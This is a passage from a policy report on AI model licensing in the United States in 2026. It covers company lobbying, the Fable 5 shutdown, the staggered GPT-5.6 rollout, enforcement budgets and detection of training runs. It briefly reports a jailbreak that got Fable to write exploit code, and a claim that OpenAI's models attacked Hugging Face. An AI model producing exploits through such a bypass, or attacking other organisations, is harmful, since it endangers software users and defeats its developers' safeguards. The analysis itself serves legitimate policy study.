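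There is also some evidence that the fear is real. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month said people building these systems believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Trent regards such talk as Anthropic's marketing, but it would be risky marketing for a company about to sell shares. OpenAI also accepted the expense of pausing training for two weeks after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) mentions. But a company worried only about lawsuits might have paused too.

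### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill was an unlikely choice for a company seeking an agency that would keep out its rivals.

The draft required no approval. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could have suspended a model. Hashim writes that the judge would have owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer.

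Under the draft, developers could have paid their own evaluators, who would have had to register but not meet any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would reduce compliance costs for small companies as well as for Anthropic. The draft would also have overridden state laws like the ones Anthropic had helped pass.

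Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics on X, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the company would rewrite the section on state laws, and that the definition of catastrophic harm came from California law. He thought courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but not with a standard so high that nobody could use the power. He also said the draft preserved liability under state common law, which answers part of Sacks's complaint. Anthropic's June framework had already listed going to court as one option, so the draft was less a reversal than a choice of one of the weakest options.

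Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Hashim also thinks business interests won out, but his explanation is more sympathetic. The government had used export controls during the summer to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and he thinks the company was trying to protect itself from arbitrary officials. That fear may be reasonable, but the resulting bill would have made all developers harder to stop, including reckless ones.

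Amodei asked for much more the following month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, as well as speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. They are still only an outline, so Barrett's prediction can't be properly tested until someone turns them into a bill.

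### How the theories compare

The table scores each theory against the record. "Neutral" means that the episode does little to confirm or refute it.

| Episode | Protection | Sincere fear | Lip service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI seeks lighter EU rules, 2022 | Against | Against | Fits |
| Altman and Microsoft ask for a license, 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI and Meta resist SB 1047, 2024 | Neutral | Against | Fits |
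| Musk supports SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Fits | Against |
| Altman rejects prior approval, 2025 | Against | Against | Fits |
| Anthropic supports state disclosure laws, 2025–26 | Neutral | Fits | Against |
| Company heads praise Hassabis's plan, 2026 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Against | Against | Fits |

The lip-service theory explains the companies' record best overall, and OpenAI's especially well. Anthropic has a mixed record. It supported binding rules when its rivals did not, but it also helped weaken SB 1047 and then wrote a weak bill of its own. The protection theory does worst, because it explains nothing here that the other two don't explain equally well. People can have several motives at once, and an executive may fear AI and still trust the company's judgment more than a regulator's.

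This evidence is incomplete because companies do much of their lobbying in private. The public learned about OpenAI's white paper through a records request and about Anthropic's bill through a leak, and both were weaker than what the companies' leaders had said publicly. Other documents might change the scores.

Even a complete lobbying record could not show how a license would affect competition, because companies can misjudge their interests and oppose a rule that would help them. Technology companies lobbied hard to soften Europe's privacy law, yet Google and Facebook gained market share for a while after it took effect. Similarly, a license could protect OpenAI if newcomers faced slow reviews, even if OpenAI had lobbied against it.

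Companies' past lobbying is a guide to what they would try to change in a licensing bill. OpenAI sought lighter duties for developers or less power for officials in Europe, as did Anthropic in California and in its draft for Congress. Legislators should therefore expect the leading companies to spend more effort weakening a license than making it harder for newcomers to get.

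## The approval system the United States improvised in 2026

While Congress argued over AI bills, the Trump administration began to influence when companies could release their best models. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay its next release. By July 9 OpenAI's model and one of Anthropic's were generally available. Anthropic had only ever offered the other to selected partners. No statute required developers to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. The episode is still the closest the United States has come to testing frontier licensing, but it involved only two companies, and officials never published the standard they were applying.

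### From Mythos to an executive order

In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company thought Mythos was too risky to distribute widely because a criminal could use the same skill to break into a bank or a hospital. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms had access through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had chosen the firms itself, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

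The administration initially opposed this kind of oversight. On his first day in office, Trump revoked a Biden order requiring AI companies to give the government their safety test results. Mythos led officials to reconsider. By early May the White House was weighing an order on vetting new models, although some officials wanted the government to see the models first without having the power to block them (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, examine their models before release (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

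A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump abandoned the draft in May, saying it might stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, reportedly helped persuade him to do so, then dropped his opposition when the review period fell to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models." A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," and would work with officials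 to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

The 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, not its release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the partners, so the government and a developer could keep it from the public indefinitely.

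The order also covers only one kind of danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. On paper, the system is even narrower than the license Senator Romney's group proposed in 2024, which covered four hazards. We therefore can't learn from it whether general gatekeeping would catch dangers nobody had foreseen.

### The directive that took Fable offline

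On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners only. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a Commerce Department directive to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

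Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive did not explain the danger in any detail. According to the company's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. With this jailbreak, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government shut down Fable over something people could already do with models it did not restrict.

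The administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amodei also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Transformer argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and used export controls because Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defenses, which supports this argument.

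On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable's customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work with federal testers, and computing power for federal research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the controls could return if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the Tunisian website Noqta.

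### The wait for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved customers. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

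OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout in which it sent officials the names of possible customers and they responded (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the company objected to making this process "the long-term default," arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems against attack.

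CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were.

### An unpublished framework and a task force

After GPT-5.6 came out, the government still had a say in who could use new models early. On July 17, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies got access to the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that this applied to Glasswing and to Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

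In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. The framework was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that didn't know which models were covered would have to ask an official whether the rules applied to it.

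In September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding." On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, which would revive the idea behind the Treasury's FINRA-style plan.

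The task force first met on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies report security breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they cited no law requiring companies to report problems promptly or correct them adequately.

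The 120 days end on February 12, 2027, after the new Congress convenes. For now, the administration can delay models but has published no rules for doing so.

### How a request came to work as permission

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming one of its critics, argued when Trump signed the June order that it would in effect create compulsory licensing. By June 26 he thought events had proved him right. In his post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, apparently not even officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

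Adam Conner makes a similar case from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration set the standard models had to meet, chose who got them early and decided when the public could have them. In his view, these steps together amounted to a license, though none did alone. The shutdown of Fable added an implicit threat to every later government request, which made the rest of the system work.

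Such a threat can be strong even when a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose officials ask Dunmore, the fictional developer from earlier sections, to delay a model for 13 days, as OpenAI did. If Dunmore refuses, they may shut the model down for 19 days, about as long as Fable was unavailable. If every lost day costs the same, Dunmore should agree only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 13 ÷ 19, or 68%. But a shutdown probably costs more per day, because customers have built the model into their products. If it costs three times as much, Dunmore should agree whenever the chance is above 23%. After what happened to Anthropic, most executives would probably put the chance higher.

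The White House rejected this account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said OpenAI had received a "green light" and an official who replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies decided the timing and scope of their releases, and the June order barred compulsory licensing.

The official reads the order too generously, because section 3(c) states only that section 3 doesn't authorize a license. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

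The denial is more convincing for GPT-5.6, because no official ordered OpenAI to wait and the company described its decision as voluntary. OpenAI might have agreed even if Fable had never gone offline, since it was already discussing the release with the government before that happened. One company's decision to cooperate is also weak evidence of a general rule. Still, it is reasonable to call this de facto licensing, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch, let officials review its customers and waited for them to finish.

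### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June 12 directive did require a license, but for exports rather than releases. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports, can privately notify a company that it needs a license to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the bureau could use this power on Fable and calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain."

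The directive cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the directive applied to foreign nationals from every country, and it didn't explain how Fable would help military intelligence. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic might have answered that export rules exempt software already in wide circulation.

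The larger dispute is over whether anything was exported. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable customer types a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. If using a model isn't a release either, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners living in the United States.

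Commerce could reply that selling access gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is known as distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and others of doing it.

The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Companies usually distribute programs as object code, which computers can run but people can't easily read. An engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code, yet the rules don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly. The comparison is persuasive, though the people who wrote those rules weren't thinking about a product that a rival could copy by using its answers.

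The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the directive named the two models and didn't mention particular answers.

Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The controls may have been unlawful, but they lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic had complied on the first evening. Courts may therefore be too slow to restrain an agency, which can control releases for weeks at a time on a doubtful legal theory if its target can't risk ignoring it until a court rules.

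### Who waited and who chose the customers

| Model | Release the company wanted | When access came | Delay | Who had access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public, from June 9 | Restored July 1 | 19 days | Nobody |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, from June 9 | Restored to some American partners from June 26 | At least 14 days | Nobody |
| GPT-5.6 | Public, from June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | Customers cleared by the government |

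These delays were far shorter than the FDA's review of a new drug. If a model stays competitive for a year, 19 days is about 5% of its commercial life. The delays therefore don't support opponents' prediction that approval would take most of a model's useful life. But they also don't show that a proper review could be as fast, because officials didn't have to test for several hazards, write down their reasons or treat many applicants consistently. The companies involved could also send senior executives to see Lutnick.

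It is hard to tell what the public got in return. Anthropic blocked one jailbreak that, by its own account, had exposed nothing especially dangerous. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong." OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during the preview and may have found real problems, but it had planned to keep testing anyway. Giving the government time to fix its own computers may also have helped, but outsiders would not be able to see that benefit.

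A license would normally have published criteria, but none existed in June. The NSA's classified test wasn't due until August 1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model or set aside money for the work. The order also gave no standard for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the test and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes.

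Officials reviewed customers by name, which is probably the most surprising part of the system. Most proposals for an AI license would let an agency decide whether a developer could release a model, or to what kinds of users. Here, a bank on the list could use GPT-5.6 to find flaws in its software two weeks before a competing bank that wasn't. That gap is short, but nothing in the order would prevent a much longer one. According to Just Security, lawyers at A&O Shearman noticed the commercial value of a place on the list and urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. A large company with a Washington office can follow that advice more easily than a startup.

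### Whether smaller developers gained or lost

Officials held back two of the industry's leaders, so the immediate burden fell on incumbents. Rivals had a few weeks when Fable was unavailable or GPT-5.6 was scarce. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI and Meta also released new models that summer, but neither is a small company. Small businesses that had built products on Fable lost access to it.

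The system hasn't publicly dealt with a small frontier developer, so nobody can say how it would treat one. To satisfy officials, Anthropic promised dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington. If officials come to expect this from every applicant, Pellow, the small developer from earlier sections, will have trouble affording it.

Experience with the process could become another advantage. Altman predicted that OpenAI's next release would go "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. Carpenter's research on drug approval would suggest the same, since the FDA moved faster for companies it already knew. A newcomer would be going through the process for the first time, as OpenAI did in June, while OpenAI would be on its second or third time. Altman's statement is only a prediction, but an unpublished process favors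 companies that have been through it before. Publishing it would help newcomers prepare.

### Capture and political control

There are some signs of industry influence. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the review period fell by two-thirds before he accepted it. The order told agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no other outside group. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. These criteria seem sensible, but if the government adopts the scale, a few large companies will have written one of the tests that their future rivals must pass.

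Just Security goes further, arguing that leading companies benefit from a vague, voluntary system because they can expect to have a say in it, and that they may prefer deals with the White House to regulation by Congress. This was a plausible forecast in early June, but it fits less well with what happened next. Anthropic lost Fable, its best product, for 19 days and complained that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Companies that had captured their regulator would not normally let it shut down one of their products. Amazon's report did set off the shutdown, but Amazon's cloud business was selling access to Fable, so it had little reason to want the model gone.

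Arbitrary political control is the clearer danger. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department had responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Another department then shut down Anthropic's newest models in a letter that gave no details of the danger. The administration's allies denied that the shutdown had anything to do with the feud.

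They may be telling the truth. Two weeks later the government also held back OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with it, and a source said that any model as capable as Mythos would be treated this way. Officials were gentler with OpenAI, but OpenAI had agreed to their request and Anthropic hadn't. The record is consistent with officials fearing a new kind of model or wanting to punish a company that kept refusing them, and some may have had both motives. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the difference in treatment had a technical basis.

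Conner's worst examples are hypothetical. He imagines the government giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He objects that officials could do these things in secret and nobody would be able to prove it. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

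This problem differs from the one Stigler described, and the remedies can conflict. Reformers usually try to prevent capture by keeping the industry at a distance from the agency, but to prevent political abuse they may want to give companies more power to resist officials, for example by appealing to a court. Anthropic's draft bill in October gave companies so much protection of this kind that the government would have struggled to stop even a dangerous model.

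### Licensing without a statute

Opponents of licensing can reasonably treat the summer as a warning. They had predicted that officials with power over releases would abuse their discretion. Within ten days of promising not to require licenses, the administration used an export rule to force a company it disliked to take its two newest models offline. Supporters can answer that nobody had proposed this system. Transformer says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls what happened the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Anthropic took much the same position on the night of the shutdown. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

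Some of the faults arose because no law had been written for the purpose. A statute could require officials to publish criteria, give reasons and decide before a release instead of three days after it. It could also specify whether officials may choose a developer's customers. These faults are an argument against improvising an approval system, but only a weak one against licensing.

Other faults could survive in a licensing agency. Congress can't make officials impartial by passing a law. An agency that disliked Anthropic could legally delay it by repeatedly asking for more tests, citing a legitimate safety concern each time. A licensing agency could also lack expertise. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, which was supposed to help design the tests. An agency that short of staff would still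 depend on the experts whom large developers could afford to send.

Commerce also did act under a statute, an export law that Congress had passed, but it stretched that law. A licensing law that told an agency only to make sure models were "safe" might be even easier to misuse, because officials would not have to argue that a conversation with a chatbot was an export. The events of that summer therefore weaken the case for a broad license more than the case for a narrow one, since officials who can refuse a model without naming a specific danger can also refuse it for reasons they won't admit.

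Even without a licensing law, developers were not free to release whatever they liked. Since June 2026, the realistic alternative to licensing in the United States has included officials who will step in when a model frightens them, using whatever law is available. Opponents of licensing usually compare it with a market in which companies make their own decisions. A narrow license with published criteria would restrict developers more than that market did in 2025, but it might well give officials less discretion than they have now.

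## Enforcing a license at home and against developers abroad

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive within hours and OpenAI agreed to wait, so the government didn't have to deal with a refusal. A licensing agency couldn't count on such cooperation. It would have to find companies that trained models without permission, test the models of companies that applied, inspect license holders and punish violations. Developers in other countries might ignore it.

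### What an agency would need

The obvious starting point for enforcement is CAISI, the small Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the office needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

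IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need as much as $84 million to do its existing jobs properly, more than eight times its 2026 appropriation. The largest items are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests. The rest would go to computing, contractors and other staff.

Britain spends more on its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release but can't block them. In 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 16 times CAISI's appropriation for the year, although the British money may have to last several years.

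The table gives a rough annual budget for an agency that licenses six developers and reviews 12 models a year. The $1 million cost of an AI engineer is Mark Thomas's estimate from his plan for a FINRA-like body. The other figures are invented.

| Task | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlicensed training | 20 analysts at $250,000 | $5 million for satellite images and data | $10 million |
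| Testing models | 40 engineers at $1 million | $3 million of computing per model | $76 million |
| Inspecting license holders | 30 inspectors at $500,000 | None | $15 million |
| Punishing violations | 40 lawyers and investigators at $250,000 | None | $10 million |
| All four | 130 people | $41 million | $111 million |

This agency would cost $111 million, which is 11 times as much as CAISI cost in 2026 but very little compared with what the industry spends. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. At that rate, the agency's budget would pay for about one day of Anthropic's computing. Six developers could cover the budget with fees of $18.5 million each.

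Hiring staff would be harder than funding the agency. Congress would have to let it offer salaries far above normal federal pay, which Thomas says Congress never does. If the agency reviewed every significant update, at 60 reviews a year, the testing line would grow to $380 million and 200 engineers. The government might not find that many, since it has trouble keeping even a director for CAISI. The last one resigned in July, and the head of CAISI's parent agency had to fill in (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Guha and colleagues wrote that no federal agency had the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and $10 million a year hasn't changed that much.

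A small office can still do useful tests. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists evaluations of several Chinese models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and joint work with the British institute. But those developers had already published the weights, so anyone could run the models, and no company was losing money waiting for CAISI to finish. A licensing agency would have to do this work against a deadline, on models that their owners keep secret.

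Punishment is the cheapest task in the table, but it only works if the fines are large enough. A company deciding whether to break the law will compare what it gains with the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that Dunmore, the fictional developer from earlier sections, would gain $300 million by skipping a six-month review, and that the agency catches half of all violators. The fine has to exceed $600 million to deter it. A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, comes to only $180 million over six months, so Dunmore would do better to break the law. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would be enough if Dunmore could pay the $1.8 billion total. If it couldn't, the agency would need another threat, such as prison for executives or an order to cut off the company's computing power.

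### Why large training runs are visible

The biggest AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 96 of them, which together can draw 15.1 gigawatts for their computers. With cooling included, that is more than New York City uses at its peak. The buildings need large outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and usually an electrical substation, all visible from above.

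This works abroad too, even without the owner's help. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use. They ruled out one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Blurred colors over the fans in one image indicated that the fans were turning, so the site was probably running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside, and estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power), with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is wide, but an agency could still use it to decide where to look.

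Images can also expose false or outdated claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of Elon Musk's Colossus in Memphis, and found that official construction timelines and permits weren't reliable on their own.

A satellite can't show what the chips are doing, however. Operators can use the same data center to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so an agency would need inspectors or the operator's records to tell the difference. Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centers and require their operators to check their customers would help.

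The agency would also have trouble detecting runs close to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in most of the bills. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 29,000 of them for 100 days. Colossus 2, the largest data center by computing power, draws 946 megawatts and has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s by one of Epoch's counts. At the same efficiency, 29,000 chips need only about 25 megawatts. Sites below 100 megawatts often escape notice, and Colossus 2 could finish the run in under three days between other jobs. A run ten times as large over the same 100 days would need about 250 megawatts, which is much harder to miss. Nobody could spot a run at the current threshold from space, so detection would depend on chip sales, cloud companies' records and employees willing to report their employers.

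Those methods should be enough for well-known American companies. OpenAI could hardly train a frontier model in secret, since hundreds of employees would know and the company would presumably want to sell it. A license would be harder to enforce against a group that rents chips under several names or a developer outside the country.

### How long falling costs leave a license useful

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that a license would bring only a few years' delay, because training costs are falling. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they accept that data centers could report heavy users, but argue that the government would eventually need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and more international cooperation than it has ever had.

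Their example was Falcon, an open model that needed 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That is too few chips to spot by satellite. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the chip time would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their own estimate of less than $1 million assumes a price near the bottom of that range, which is fair for someone renting in bulk.

Better figures now exist to test the prediction. The important one is how quickly better methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also reports that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing every year. At these rates, training a model of fixed ability becomes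 about 15 times cheaper each year.

Suppose a dangerous model costs $500 million to train today (an invented figure). After *t* years the cost is

$500 million ÷ 15ᵗ

which reaches $1 million after about 2.3 years. At the slow end of Epoch's range it takes 5.7 years, and at the fast end 1.4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at a rate beyond even the fast end. So "a few years" has held up well as a forecast, perhaps even as a generous one.

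The cost might fall more slowly for a small group. The Epoch essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy," and some of the measured gains seem to appear only in very large training runs, which a group with $1 million can't afford. Other gains come from training on the output of a better model, so the group would first need access to one.

A more widely quoted figure measures the cost of running a finished model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of an answer at a set standard on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This doesn't help anyone train a model without a license, but it does mean that once a dangerous model gets out, almost anyone can afford to use it.

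Epoch estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, so small groups still can't afford to train the newest ones even as older ones become cheap. A license would keep working on the newest models but would become less effective for each of them a few years later, unless the agency kept lowering the threshold and policing more developers.

A two-year delay could be very useful against some dangers. If a model is good at hacking, the delay gives hospitals and banks time to fix their software. If a model helps people make pathogens, the delay is less useful unless governments use it to stockpile vaccines or control laboratory supplies.

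But a license may not get two years. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to a November report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer said in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release just five months before that September. Kapoor and Narayanan worried that a small group would one day be able to train such a model cheaply, but a large foreign company built one first and gave it away.

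### Companies and researchers who might leave

People who say a license would push AI offshore can mean that developers would move abroad, that researchers would, or that customers would switch to foreign models, and each claim needs different evidence.

If the law requires a license to sell a model to Americans, a developer needs one wherever it has its headquarters. A Swiss drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and Dunmore would still need the licensing agency's approval to sell there if it moved to Singapore. Moving would free it only from the rules on how it trains its models.

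Moving the training would also be expensive. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Most of the large sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States. Developers are more likely to build their next site abroad than to move these. The fifth largest site on Epoch's list by power is already in Malaysia. The American government has some control over where developers build, because American companies design the best chips and exporters often need its permission to ship them.

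No leading American developer has announced that it is moving abroad because of the government's interventions in 2026. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Small companies can move more easily. Manus, a startup with no giant data center to leave behind, builds AI agents on top of other companies' models. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury asked questions about an American investment in it.

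Economists have measured this kind of movement in older industries. Rema Hanna studied American multinationals between 1966 and 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act's amendments caused regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, a modest shift. The shift was larger in battery recycling. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that babies' health got worse within two miles of Mexican recycling plants.

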